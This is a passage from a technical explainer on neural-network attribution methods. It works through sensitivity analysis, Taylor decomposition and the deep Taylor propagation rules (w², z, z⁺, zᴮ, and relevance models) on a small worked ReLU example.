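| $-\delta$ times the sign of each derivative | $\delta\, \lvert\partial f/\partial x_p\rvert$ | (1, 2) | Absolute sensitivity |
| $-\delta\, x$ | $\delta\, x_p\, \partial f/\partial x_p$ | (3, 2) | Gradient × input |

The second row is what Simonyan and colleagues used for grayscale images. It also comes from steepest descent, but with a limit on how much any single pixel may change instead of on the total distance. The third row comes from shrinking the whole input slightly towards zero. It gives $x_1$ the higher score, whereas the other two rows give $x_2$ the higher score.

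Being a special case of Taylor decomposition is therefore little reason by itself to prefer a method. Scoring inputs by their squared derivatives is one special case, but others rank the inputs differently. To prefer squared derivatives, one needs a reason to compare the input with a point in the direction of steepest descent.

That direction also depends on the units of the inputs. If we convert a length input from meters to centimeters, its value rises by a factor of 100, its derivative falls by the same factor, and its sensitivity score falls by a factor of 10,000. Gradient × input stays the same. The choice of units matters little for pixels, which all have the same scale, but an ecological model may combine temperatures with distances. Baehrens and colleagues standardized their chemical data by its mean and variance before training, which removes the dependence on units but makes the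 scores depend on how much each feature varies in the training set.

### Almost all of the score remains unassigned

In the calculation with $\delta = 0.01$, the inputs receive 0.04 of the score of 5. The other 4.96, or 99.2%, is the zero-order term. The inputs' share shrinks to zero as $\delta$ does. Montavon and colleagues acknowledge this, classifying the resulting heatmap as positive but not conservative and adding that only the relative sizes of the scores are meaningful. Their formula for sensitivity analysis therefore has a proportionality sign instead of an equals sign.

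Montavon and colleagues introduce Taylor decomposition with an expansion at a root point, where the score is zero, whereas the score at $\xi$ is nearly that of the input. Their result that sensitivity analysis is a special case therefore holds if the definition allows any expansion point, but fails if it requires a root.

One might hope to repair this by taking a longer step in the same direction until the score runs out. For the example network, it doesn't work:

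| $\delta$ | Expansion point | Score there | First-order terms | Error $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (2.98, 1) | 4.96 | (0.04, 0) | 0 |
| 0.5 | (2, 1) | 3 | (2, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 0) | 1 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | 0 | (4, 0) | 1 |

The expansion is exact up to $\delta = 0.5$, and its terms grow in proportion to the step. Beyond that, hidden neuron 2 is off and the gradient at the expansion point is (1, 2) instead of (2, 0). The terms therefore no longer equal $\delta$ times the sensitivity scores, and the expansion falls 1 short of the prediction of 5. The line reaches a root at (−1, 1), where the terms are (4, 0) if we use the gradient from the side where neuron 1 is active. These terms match the original sensitivity scores only by coincidence. They sum to 4, and no step along this line gives terms that sum to 5.

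Multiplying the sensitivity scores by 5/4 gives (5, 0). This happens to match the heatmap from the nearest root, (0.5, 0.25), because the derivative with respect to $x_2$ is zero in both cases. The rescaling is equivalent to assuming that hidden neuron 2 never switches off. The rescaled heatmap is consistent by construction, like the one that spreads the score evenly over all pixels, but it no longer comes from a valid expansion of this network.

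### The exact case of a single neuron

For one ReLU neuron the longer step does work. An active neuron computes $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$, and its gradient is the list of its weights, which stays the same until the neuron switches off. There is no second neuron to change the slope on the way. Moving by $\delta$ in the direction of steepest descent lowers the activation by $\delta \sum_i w_i^2$, so it reaches zero at

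$$\delta = \frac{f(x)}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Substituting this value into the first-order terms gives

$$R_i(x) = \frac{w_i^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'}^2}\, f(x)$$

These are the sensitivity scores $w_i^2$, rescaled so that they add up to the activation. The zero-order term vanishes, no relevance is negative, and the heatmap is consistent. The expansion point is also the nearest root, because the shortest path from a point to a plane is perpendicular to the plane, as is the weight vector.

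Hidden neuron 1 has weights (1, 2) and an activation of 4. Its squared weights are (1, 4) and sum to 5, so $\delta$ is 4/5 = 0.8, the nearest root is (2.2, −0.6), and the relevances are (0.8, 3.2). Hidden neuron 2 has weights (1, −2) and an activation of 1. Its nearest root is (2.8, 1.4), and its relevances are (0.2, 0.8).

The equivalence requires every real number to be a valid input. The root of neuron 1 has a negative second coordinate. If the inputs were pixel intensities that cannot fall below zero, this root would not be a permitted image, and the equivalence would no longer hold for the nearest permitted root.

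Even when the equivalence holds, rescaling does not remove one awkward feature of sensitivity analysis, which is that the input affects the total but not the proportions. As long as neuron 1 is active, $x_1$ gets a fifth of its activation and $x_2$ gets four fifths. At the input (3, 0), the activation is 2, and $x_2$ gets 1.6 of it even though $x_2$ is zero. This happens because the nearest root is (2.6, −0.8), so the decomposition compares an $x_2$ of zero with one of −0.8. That comparison makes sense if −0.8 is a meaningful value for $x_2$, but very little sense if zero means that the feature is absent.

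Montavon and colleagues build one of their propagation rules, the $w^2$-rule, by adding up shares of this kind over all the neurons in a layer. This does not by itself show that sensitivity analysis of the whole network is also a special case of the layered method.

### Trying a small step at every layer

Montavon and colleagues derive their result for the network as a whole and do not test it on the layer-by-layer procedure, but the example network is small enough to do that test by hand.

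The decomposition starts at the output, which is the sum of the hidden activations $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 1$. Its gradient with respect to them is (1, 1). A small step with $\delta = 0.01$ leads to the expansion point (3.99, 0.99), where the sum is 4.98, and each hidden neuron receives a relevance of 0.01. So far this is ordinary sensitivity analysis with the hidden neurons as inputs.

The layered method next treats the relevance of each hidden neuron as a function of the inputs and expands that function. But the relevance of neuron 1 is 0.01 at (3, 1) and at every nearby input, because it depends only on a gradient that does not change. A constant function has a derivative of zero, so all the first-order terms are zero and neither input receives any relevance. The entire score is now in the zero-order terms, 4.98 from the first expansion and 0.02 from the second.

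The same thing happens in any ReLU network, as a formula by Sixt and Landgraf makes clear. They differentiate the relevance of a neuron and allow for the possibility that its expansion point moves when the activations change. In the simplest case, with $g_k$ for the constant derivative of the output with respect to $h_k$ and $\tilde{h}_k$ for the corresponding coordinate of the expansion point, the relevance and its derivative are

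$$R_k = g_k\,(h_k - \tilde{h}_k), \qquad \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial h_k} = g_k \Big(1 - \frac{\partial \tilde{h}_k}{\partial h_k}\Big)$$

A small step sets the expansion point to $\tilde{h}_k = h_k - \delta g_k$. If $h_k$ rises by 0.1, so does the expansion point, which means the bracket is zero and no relevance is passed down. With a fixed expansion point, the bracket is 1 and the relevance changes with the activation. The small step therefore produces an empty heatmap, but Sixt and Landgraf's definition of the layered method still allows it, because the definition only requires an expansion point that lies in the right linear region and differs from the activations.

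Deep Taylor decomposition avoids this at the top of the example network by expanding at hidden activations of zero, which is an actual root of the sum. The hidden neurons then receive their full activations, 4 and 1, as relevance. Suppose we keep this part and take small steps only in the layer below, one for each neuron, along its own direction of steepest descent. Neurons 1 and 2 each contribute $\delta(1, 4)$, because squaring removes the sign of neuron 2's second weight. The total is $\delta(2, 8)$.

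Sensitivity analysis of the whole network gives $\delta(4, 0)$. The two calculations differ in whether they square the weights before or after adding them, with both sums running over the active neurons $j$:

$$\text{separate steps: } \ \delta \sum_j w_{ij}^2 \qquad\qquad \text{whole network: } \ \delta \Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\Big)^2$$

For $x_2$ the weights are 2 and −2. Their squares add up to 8, but the weights themselves add up to 0. The two results agree for an input that feeds only one active neuron, but they usually differ in a network where most inputs feed many neurons. Both are correct, because near (3, 1) the output does not react to $x_2$ but both hidden neurons do. However, a user who wants to know how a small change affects the prediction needs the 0, which the separate expansions lose.

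We can get (4, 0), up to a scale factor, from the hidden neurons by giving both the same expansion point, (2.98, 1), which comes from the gradient of the whole network. Each neuron then contributes (0.02, 0), and the sum is (0.04, 0), the same as before. But this is only the single expansion of the whole function, written as a sum over neurons. We lose the separate choice of expansion point for each neuron, which is what makes the layered method easier than searching for a root of the whole network.

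Sensitivity analysis is therefore, up to a constant factor, a special case of a single Taylor expansion of the whole network, but one that leaves nearly all of the score unattributed. For a single active neuron with unrestricted inputs, rescaling the sensitivity scores gives a complete decomposition. Neither result makes sensitivity analysis a special case of deep Taylor decomposition, and the 2015 paper does not claim that it is one. The paper introduces the two methods as separate variants of Taylor decomposition.

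## How is relevance passed back through one layer?

In a network with one hidden layer, deep Taylor decomposition first divides the output score among the hidden neurons, then divides each hidden neuron's share among the inputs. Montavon and colleagues use this case to derive their propagation rules, the formulas that divide a neuron's relevance among the neurons below it. The supplement to their paper has four such rules, which give four different heatmaps for the example network. Each heatmap sums to the output score of 5.

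### From the output to the hidden neurons

Montavon and colleagues call networks like the example detection-pooling networks, because the hidden layer detects features of the input and the output neuron pools them by adding up the hidden activations $x_j$ to give the output $x_k = \sum_j x_j$. In the example, the hidden activations are 4 and 1, and no bias is above zero.

The output neuron starts with the whole score as its relevance, so $R_k = x_k = 5$. Because $R_k$ is the sum of the hidden activations, its derivatives with respect to them are all 1 and its first-order Taylor expansion is exact. We therefore only need to choose the root point.

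Any two numbers that add up to zero are a root of this sum. The nearest one to (4, 1) is (1.5, −1.5), and expanding there would give each hidden neuron a relevance of 2.5. But a ReLU neuron cannot have an activation of −1.5. If we allow only activations that are zero or above, the sum has a single root, at which every activation is zero. The relevance of each hidden neuron is then

$$R_j = 1 \cdot (x_j - 0) = x_j$$

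Each hidden neuron therefore receives relevance equal to its activation, 4 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2. The shares still add up to 5, and neither is negative.

### Searching for a root along a line

Since $R_j$ equals $x_j$, we know how the relevance of a hidden neuron depends on the inputs:

$$R_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

This function has only two linear pieces, one where the neuron is active and one where it is off. Each neuron has its own expansion and root point, so it doesn't matter if other neurons switch on or off between the input and that root. In the expansion of the whole network, such switches changed the gradient and left part of the score unexplained.

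A neuron that is off has no relevance to pass on. The input is already a root of its function, so $x - \tilde{x}$ is zero. For an active neuron, Montavon and colleagues choose a search direction $v$, which has one component per input and can differ from neuron to neuron. They look for a root on the line $\tilde{x} = x + t v$:

1. At the root, the neuron's total is exactly zero: $\sum_i (x_i + t v_i) w_{ij} + b_j = 0$.
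2. The part without $t$ is the neuron's activation, which equals $R_j$. Solving for $t$ gives $t = -R_j / \sum_i v_i w_{ij}$.
3. The difference in each input is $x_i - \tilde{x}_i = -t v_i = v_i R_j / \sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'j}$.
4. The derivative of $R_j$ with respect to input $i$ is the weight $w_{ij}$. Multiplying it by the difference gives the relevance that input $i$ receives from neuron $j$.

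Adding up what an input receives from all the hidden neurons gives the general rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{v_i^{(j)} w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'}^{(j)} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

The superscript indicates that each neuron can have its own direction. Multiplying $v$ by a constant changes nothing, because the constant cancels. The formula fails only if $\sum_i v_i w_{ij} = 0$, because the line then runs parallel to the boundary between the active and inactive sides and never reaches it.

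Relevance is conserved because the fractions for one neuron add up to 1. The inputs together receive exactly $R_j$ from neuron $j$, and $\sum_j R_j = x_k$ from all the neurons. This holds for every direction for which the formula works.

No fraction is negative if the direction satisfies $v_i w_{ij} \geq 0$ for every input. This means that on the way from $x$ to the root, each input either stays the same or changes in a way that lowers the neuron's total.

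The formula can also be derived without Taylor expansions. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) starts with a reference amount for every connection, taken from the network's forward computation. An entropy principle then requires the relevance to flow back in the same proportions. The result has the same form as the general rule, with the reference amounts in place of $v_i w_{ij}$. Neither derivation determines the proportions by itself, since this one needs the reference amounts and the Taylor derivation needs a search direction.

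### Unrestricted inputs

If every real number is a valid input, Montavon and colleagues choose the nearest root. The direction is then the neuron's own weight vector, $v_i = w_{ij}$, and the result is the $w^2$-rule:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{w_{ij}^2}{\lVert w_j \rVert^2}$$

Here $\lVert w_j \rVert^2$ is the sum of the neuron's squared weights, so each neuron passes on the rescaled sensitivity scores from the single-neuron case. These scores are never negative, so the heatmap is consistent. The search line always reaches a root unless all the weights are zero, in which case a neuron with no positive bias outputs zero anyway.

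Montavon and colleagues note that the $w^2$-rule resembles older methods that rank inputs by the absolute values of the network's weights. Those methods give one ranking for the whole network, while the $w^2$-rule also depends on the input through the relevances $R_j$. In the example, the values of $R_j$ never change the proportions in which relevance is divided between the inputs, because both neurons have squared weights in the ratio 1 to 4.

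### Moving towards a point where the neuron is off

For restricted inputs, the nearest root may not be permitted, so Montavon and colleagues search along a segment that starts at $x$ and ends at some permitted point $c$, where the neuron is off. The direction is $v = x - c$, and the denominator of the general rule becomes

$$\sum_i v_i w_{ij} = \Big(\sum_i x_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big) - \Big(\sum_i c_i w_{ij} + b_j\Big)$$

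For an active neuron, the first bracket equals $R_j$, which is positive. If the second is zero or negative, the denominator is at least $R_j$, so the rule never divides by zero. The total also reaches zero somewhere between $x$ and $c$. That point is the root, and it is a permitted input because these domains contain the whole segment between any two of their points. To show that a rule works, it is therefore enough to find a $c$ in the domain that makes the second bracket zero or negative.

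**The z-rule.** The simplest end point is the origin, with $v = x$. All the weighted inputs vanish there and only the bias remains, which is not above zero. The rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Bach and colleagues had already proposed this rule without deriving it from a Taylor expansion. It is valid for unrestricted inputs, non-negative inputs and pixel values in a range that includes zero.

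The z-rule is conservative, but it can assign negative relevance. With this rule, the product $v_i w_{ij}$ is $x_i w_{ij}$, the input's term in the neuron's total. This term is negative when the input and its weight have opposite signs. In hidden neuron 2, the second term is −2, so moving $x_2$ from 1 to 0 raises the neuron's total, and $x_2$ gets negative relevance.

These negative values cannot become arbitrarily large in this type of network. The denominator is $R_j - b_j$, so the rule multiplies each term $x_i w_{ij}$ by a factor between 0 and 1, which is 4/5 for neuron 1 and 1 for neuron 2. This factor is also the fraction of the path from the origin to $x$ on which the neuron is active. With one hidden layer and no positive biases, the z-rule therefore gives the same heatmap as integrated gradients starting at the origin. For the example network, that heatmap was (5.4, −0.4).

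Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) prove in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors* that the z-rule agrees with gradient × input if each bias is treated as an additional input with the constant value 1. In the example, Montavon and colleagues' version of the z-rule instead divides the bias of −1 between the inputs in the ratio 3 to 2, which gives (5.4, −0.4), compared with (6, 0) for gradient × input.

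For a neuron without a bias, the root of the z-rule is the origin. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues (2022) consider this a weakness because the origin is far from the actual input and comparing the input with it is likely to bring in irrelevant factors.

**The z⁺-rule.** If the inputs are never negative, there is an end point that prevents negative relevance. Set every input with a positive weight to zero and leave the others as they are. Only terms with negative weights and the bias remain, so the neuron is off. The direction is $v_i = x_i$ where the weight is positive and 0 elsewhere. With $w_{ij}^+$ for the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise, the rule is

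$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}^+}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}^+}\, R_j$$

Both factors in the numerator are non-negative, so the heatmap is consistent. An input with a negative weight has the same value at the root as in the original, so it receives no relevance from that neuron.

In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues break the computation into four short steps, which take very little code. For the example network:

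1. Add up the positive terms of each neuron: 3 + 2 = 5 for neuron 1, and 3 for neuron 2.
2. Divide each neuron's relevance by this sum: 4/5 = 0.8 and 1/3.
3. Send these numbers back through the positive weights. For $x_1$ this gives 0.8 + 1/3 ≈ 1.133, and for $x_2$ it gives 2 × 0.8 = 1.6.
4. Multiply by the inputs, 3 and 1. The heatmap is (3.4, 1.6).

The z⁺ root is usually not the nearest permitted root. Finding the nearest one would mean solving an optimization problem for each neuron, so Montavon and colleagues instead use a segment that certainly contains a root. With non-negative inputs, the nearest permitted roots in the example are (1, 0) for neuron 1 and (2.8, 1.4) for neuron 2. They give relevances of (2, 2) and (0.2, 0.8), and a heatmap of (2.2, 2.8). This heatmap is also consistent, but $x_2$ now has the larger share. The z⁺-rule's main advantage over this alternative is convenience,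 unless one has another reason to keep the inputs with negative weights fixed.

**The zᴮ-rule.** Pixel values usually have a lower limit $l_i$ and an upper limit $h_i$. Montavon and colleagues assume that zero lies within these limits, so $l_i \leq 0 \leq h_i$. The permitted images form a box, and the search goes towards the corner of the box where the neuron's total is lowest. At that corner, pixels with positive weights have their lowest value and pixels with negative weights their highest. No term is then above zero, so the neuron is off. With $w_{ij}^-$ for the weight if it is negative and zero otherwise, the amount that input $i$ adds to the neuron's total, compared with the corner, is

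$$m_{ij} = (x_i - l_i)\, w_{ij}^+ + (x_i - h_i)\, w_{ij}^-$$

The rule divides the neuron's relevance in proportion to these amounts:

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\, \frac{m_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} m_{i'j}}$$

No share is negative, because the first product in $m_{ij}$ has two non-negative factors and the second has two non-positive factors.

Under this rule, even a black pixel can have relevance. In the digit images of the 2015 paper, black is −0.5 and white is 1.5. A black pixel with a weight of 1 gets no relevance, because it already has the value that lowers the neuron's total most. If the weight is −1, the pixel's numerator is (−0.5 − 1.5) × (−1) = 2, the largest value possible for that weight. This makes sense for a digit such as "0", which needs a dark center as well as a bright ring. The z-rule and z⁺-rule never give relevance to an input of zero.

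### The four rules on the example network

For the zᴮ-rule, let both inputs range from −1 to 3. The roots and relevances for the input (3, 1) are:

| Rule | Root for neuron 1 | Relevances from neuron 1 | Root for neuron 2 | Relevances from neuron 2 | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | (2.2, −0.6) | (0.8, 3.2) | (2.8, 1.4) | (0.2, 0.8) | (1, 4) |
| z | (0.6, 0.2) | (2.4, 1.6) | (0, 0) | (3, −2) | (5.4, −0.4) |
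| z⁺ | (0.6, 0.2) | (2.4, 1.6) | (2, 1) | (1, 0) | (3.4, 1.6) |
| zᴮ | (1, 0) | (2, 2) | (2.5, 1.25) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2.5, 2.5) |

Both weights of neuron 1 are positive, so the z-rule and the z⁺-rule both divide its activation of 4 in the ratio of the two terms, 3 to 2. The $w^2$-rule uses only the weights, so it assigns more relevance to $x_2$ even though $x_1$ is three times as large. For this neuron, the zᴮ-rule multiplies each input's distance from its lower limit by its weight. The distances are 4 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, and the products are both 4, so the inputs receive equal shares.

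Neuron 2 computes 3 − 2 = 1, and the rules differ in how they treat $x_2$, the input that reduced the activation. The z-rule assigns 3 to $x_1$ and −2 to $x_2$. The z⁺-rule cancels the −2 against part of the 3, which leaves 1 for $x_1$ and nothing for $x_2$. The other two rules give $x_2$ positive relevance. At their roots, $x_2$ is 1.4 or 1.25, and lowering it to its actual value of 1 raises the activation. The positive relevance therefore reflects that $x_2$ is low, but in a heatmap it is easy to misread as evidence that $x_2$ is high.

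*Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) lists two core design choices in deep Taylor decomposition: where to place the root, and how to redistribute the bias term among the inputs. For a single active neuron, they amount to the same choice. The relevance of an input can be written as

$$w_{ij}(x_i - \tilde{x}_i) = x_i w_{ij} - \tilde{x}_i w_{ij}$$

At a root, the amounts $-\tilde{x}_i w_{ij}$ add up to the bias, so all four rules start with the same terms and add corrections that sum to the bias. For neuron 1, the terms are 3 and 2, and the bias is −1. The corrections are −0.6 and −0.4 under the z-rule, −1 and 0 under the zᴮ-rule, and −2.2 and +1.2 under the $w^2$-rule. Neuron 2 has no bias, so its corrections sum to zero and only move relevance from one input to the other. The z⁺-rule, for example, moves 2 from $x_1$ to $x_2$.

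The zᴮ-rule depends on input limits that are not part of the network. If both inputs range from −10 to 10, the heatmap changes from (2.5, 2.5) to about (1.9, 3.1). As the limits move further out in both directions, the input values matter less, and the shares approach the ratio of the absolute weights, 1 to 2. Pixels have natural limits, but for an input such as income or temperature someone has to choose them.

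Each neuron has its own root, so none of the four heatmaps is a comparison between the input and a single alternative input. For example, the z⁺ root of neuron 2 is (2, 1), where neuron 1 is still active with a value of 3. The separate roots also allow $x_2$ to receive relevance, since a single expansion of the whole network in the linear region of (3, 1) would always give it zero.

### What a search direction implies about the data

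Montavon and colleagues choose the direction based on which inputs are possible. Kindermans and colleagues argue that it should instead follow how the data vary when the feature of interest changes. They model the data as a signal that the neuron should detect plus distractors that it should ignore. A neuron's weights have to cancel the distractors, so they need not point in the signal's direction.

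Suppose that in hidden neuron 2, $x_1$ measures a signal $s$ plus twice a disturbance $d$, and $x_2$ measures only $d$. The neuron computes $x_1 - 2x_2 = s + 2d - 2d = s$, so it recovers the signal. At (3, 1), both $s$ and $d$ are 1. A change in the signal affects only $x_1$, so the matching search direction is (1, 0), and all of the neuron's relevance goes to $x_1$. The $w^2$-rule gives 0.8 of it to $x_2$, which contains no signal. The z-rule gives 3 and −2, mixing the disturbance into both shares. The z⁺-rule happens to give the right answer here because the only positive weight belongs to the input with the signal.

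In this model, using the z-rule means assuming that the data contain no noise, and using the $w^2$-rule means assuming that the signal lies along the weights. Kindermans and colleagues propose two alternatives. Their $w^+$-rule searches along the weights but leaves inputs of zero unchanged, so they get no relevance. For neuron 1 at the input (3, 0), it would assign the entire activation of 2 to $x_1$, whereas the $w^2$-rule assigns 1.6 of it to $x_2$. Their $a^+$-rule estimates the direction of the signal from data by regressing each input on the neuron's total before the ReLU. It also leaves out inactive inputs when the layer below is made of ReLU neurons.

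Kindermans and colleagues tried the rules on handwritten digits with increasing amounts of random noise, using a network with 200 hidden neurons. On images without noise, the z-rule gave crisp heatmaps, partly because the background pixels were zero, but its heatmaps deteriorated as the noise increased. The heatmaps from the two new rules changed much less. However, the $w^+$-rule spread positive relevance over the entire image. Kindermans and colleagues judged the heatmaps by eye and called for benchmarks in which the relevant part of the input is known. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt the z-rule on noisy inputs, but it does not establish that the learned direction is better.

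### Why the biases must not be positive

Suppose the bias of neuron 1 were +1 instead of −1, with non-negative inputs. Its activation would be at least 1 for every permitted input, so none of them would be a root. The z⁺ formula would still assign relevance. At (3, 1), the activation would be 6, and the inputs would receive 3.6 and 2.4. But the corresponding root, (−0.6, −0.2), is not a permitted input, and the formula would attribute the bias's contribution of 1 to the inputs.

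The z-rule can fail more seriously by giving inputs relevance of the wrong sign. Suppose a neuron has weights (1, −2), a bias of +1 and the input (1.8, 1). Its activation is 0.8, but the two weighted inputs, 1.8 and −2, add up to −0.2 without the bias. The rule gives −7.2 to $x_1$ and 8 to $x_2$. Those values add up to 0.8, but both signs are wrong because $x_1$ raised the activation and $x_2$ lowered it.

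Requiring $b_j \leq 0$ rules out these cases because it guarantees that the neuron is off at the end of each search segment. The condition is stricter than necessary for the z⁺-rule and the zᴮ-rule. For example, with limits of −1 and 3 and a bias of +1, neuron 1 has a total of −1 − 2 + 1 = −2 at its corner, so the segment still contains a root. The condition also ensures that an input of zero switches off all the hidden neurons at once, so the network can reach the root used in the top step, where every hidden activation is zero.

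Someone who trains a network for this purpose can require its biases to be zero or negative. Montavon and colleagues did this in their digit experiments by starting all biases at zero and never letting them become positive. They recommend the same in their tutorial, adding that negative biases make fewer neurons active, which helps keep the relevance of different features separate.

Networks trained by others usually have some positive biases. Montavon and colleagues treat a positive bias as an extra neuron that can receive relevance, and add it to the denominator of the rule. With a bias of +1, neuron 1 passes 3 and 2 to its inputs and 1 to the bias. This seems more accurate than dividing the full 6 between the inputs, but the heatmap no longer adds up to the prediction, so it is not conservative in the original sense.

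### The gradient at the boundary

Sixt and Landgraf object to using the origin as an expansion point. They criticize the bias condition, which they understand was meant mainly to make the origin a root. With all biases at −1, the output at the origin is zero, but the gradient is also zero.

The objection is correct for a single expansion of the whole network at the origin, and the 2015 paper justifies the condition with such an expansion. The objection does not affect the four propagation rules in a one-layer network. For the z-rule, the origin is only the far end of the segment searched for an expansion point. Neuron 1 has a total of −1 at the origin, and the rule expands it at (0.6, 0.2), where its total first reaches zero.

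At (0.6, 0.2), the rules by convention use the gradient from the active side of the kink, which is (1, 2). We can justify this by expanding at a point slightly before the boundary. At (0.63, 0.21), neuron 1 has an activation of 0.05 and an unambiguous gradient of (1, 2). The first-order terms are 2.37 and 1.58, and adding the zero-order term of 0.05 gives a total of 4. As the expansion point approaches the boundary, the zero-order term goes to zero and the first-order terms approach 2.4 and 1.6, the values in the table.

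In their 2016 workshop summary, Montavon and colleagues put the root in the neuron's "active set", at a point where the output is near zero. Samek and colleagues also place the reference point on the active side, and Sixt and Landgraf use the active-side gradient in their own derivation of the rules. The method's critics and developers therefore agree on the calculation for a single layer. They begin to disagree over deeper networks, where a hidden neuron's relevance is no longer just its activation.

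## What allows the step to be repeated through many layers?

With one hidden layer, a hidden neuron's relevance equals its activation, which is a known, simple function of the inputs. In a deeper network, the relevance also depends on all the layers above and has no simple formula to expand. Montavon and colleagues therefore replace the true relevance with a simpler function, which they call a relevance model.

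### Relevance without a simple formula

One more ReLU neuron makes the example network deep enough to show the problem. Instead of adding the hidden activations $h_1 = 4$ and $h_2 = 1$, let the output be

$$\max(0,\ h_1 - 2h_2) = 4 - 2 = 2$$

Only $h_1$ has a positive weight, so the z⁺-rule assigns all the relevance to neuron 1. Its relevance $R_1$ is 2, although its activation is still 4. If $h_2$ rose, the output and $R_1$ would both fall, so $R_1$ depends on both hidden neurons.

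Samek, Arras and colleagues point out in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that a neuron's relevance is always a function of the activations in the layer below, because the forward computation and the backward propagation are both deterministic. But evaluating this function requires computing every layer up to the output and then propagating relevance back down. Searching for its roots would bring back the difficulties the layered method was meant to avoid.

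The example is small enough to write the function out. While all three neurons are active,

$$R_1 = h_1 - 2h_2 = (x_1 + 2x_2 - 1) - 2(x_1 - 2x_2) = -x_1 + 6x_2 - 1$$

This is also the network's output, so the gradient of the output is (−1, 6).

### Learning the relevance from data

One of the two relevance models in the 2015 paper is a small network trained to predict a neuron's relevance. Montavon and colleagues call it the min-max relevance model. For a neuron $k$, it predicts

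$$\hat{R}_k = \sum_j y_j, \qquad y_j = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i v_{ij} + a_j\Big), \qquad a_j = \min\Big(0,\ \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big)$$

The $x_i$ are activations in the layer below, and the $R_l$ are relevances already computed in the layer above. Training adjusts the weights $v$ and offsets $d_j$ to minimize the average squared difference between $\hat{R}_k$ and the true relevance.

The model has the same structure as a network with one hidden layer, so the same propagation rules apply. Its biases $a_j$ are never positive, as those rules require. The biases also carry information from the upper layers. If nothing relevant in those layers matches the feature that unit $j$ detects, a strongly negative $a_j$ keeps the unit off.

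For neuron 1 in the example, a single unit with weights (−1, 6) and bias −1 would predict the relevance exactly for inputs near (3, 1). The z⁺-rule would then assign relevance 0 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$, because only the weight on $x_2$ is positive.

The main drawback of these relevance models is that they need extra training. A large network may already have taken weeks or months to train, and it would need relevance models for its many neurons. The heatmap also adds up to the predicted relevance instead of the true relevance, so it is conservative only up to the fitting error. Since the training problem is not convex, it is not guaranteed to have a unique solution.

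Montavon and colleagues tried the min-max model on handwritten digits, using a network with two layers of 400 detection neurons each. They judged its heatmaps similar in quality to those of a second relevance model that needs no training. For large image classifiers, they used only the training-free model.

### Activation times a constant

The training-free model assumes that each neuron's relevance is its activation times a positive constant, $R_k = x_k c_k$. This is true of the output neuron, with $c_k = 1$, because its relevance is its activation. In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues show how the assumption carries over from one layer to the next:

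1. Suppose that $R_k = x_k c_k$ for every neuron $k$ in the upper layer. Then $R_k$ behaves like a ReLU neuron with weights $w_{jk} c_k$ and bias $b_k c_k$. Since $c_k$ is positive, the weights keep their signs and the bias stays at or below zero.
2. The propagation rules for one layer therefore apply. The constant $c_k$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator of each share, so it cancels.
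3. The z⁺-rule gives neuron $j$ in the layer below a relevance that contains its activation $x_j$ as a factor. Taking out this factor leaves $R_j = x_j c_j$ with

$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+ \, \frac{x_k}{\sum_{j'} x_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, c_k$$

No part of this expression is negative. If $c_j$ is also approximately constant, the same argument applies to the layer below, and so on down to the inputs.

The middle fraction is a neuron's activation divided by the sum of its positive terms, so it measures how much excitation remains after the negative terms and the bias reduce it. Without negative weights or biases, the fraction is always 1 for an active neuron, and $c_j$ is exactly constant as long as no neuron in the upper layers switches on or off. Otherwise, $c_j$ changes with the activations.

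Montavon and colleagues argue that $c_j$ varies little because its dependence on $x_j$ is "diluted by two nested sums". Suppose that an upper neuron receives 100 terms of +1 and 50 terms of −1, so that its activation is 50 and the fraction is 50/100, or 0.5. Doubling one of the positive activations changes the fraction to 51/101, or about 0.505. The relevance of the neuron with that activation roughly doubles, almost entirely because of the change in $x_j$ rather than in $c_j$.

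The 2015 paper also applies the argument to layers in which several detection neurons feed a pooling neuron. In these layers, the constant also includes a pooling ratio, which is the pooled value divided by the sum of the detection activations. For max-pooling over activations of 4 and 1, the ratio is 4/5. Swapping the two activations or doubling both leaves the ratio unchanged, but raising the 1 to 4 lowers it to 1/2.

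### How constant is the constant?

In the deeper example, $c_1$ is 2/4 = 0.5. Neuron 1 divides its relevance of 2 in the ratio of its terms, 3 to 2, so the inputs receive 1.2 and 0.8.

If $h_2$ rises from 1 to 1.5 while $h_1$ stays at 4, the output falls to 1 and $c_1$ falls to 0.25. An input of (3.25, 0.875) produces exactly these activations, so a small change in the input can halve $c_1$, which was supposed to be constant.

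The assumption also gives $x_1$ the wrong direction of influence. With $c_1$ fixed at 0.5, the relevance of neuron 1 would be $0.5x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, which rises with $x_1$. The true relevance falls as $x_1$ rises, because $x_1$ also excites neuron 2, which inhibits the output. Expanding the true relevance gives quite different shares:

| Function expanded | Search from (3, 1) | Root | Relevances |
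|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance model, $0.5h_1$ | Lower both inputs in proportion | (0.6, 0.2) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| True relevance | Lower both inputs in proportion | (1, 0.33) | (−2, 4) |
| True relevance | Lower only $x_2$ | (3, 0.67) | (0, 2) |

Each of the three rows adds up to 2. The last row is the z⁺-rule's result for a function with weights (−1, 6), and it matches the ideal min-max model. The training-free method instead gives the larger share to $x_1$, the input that lowers the score.

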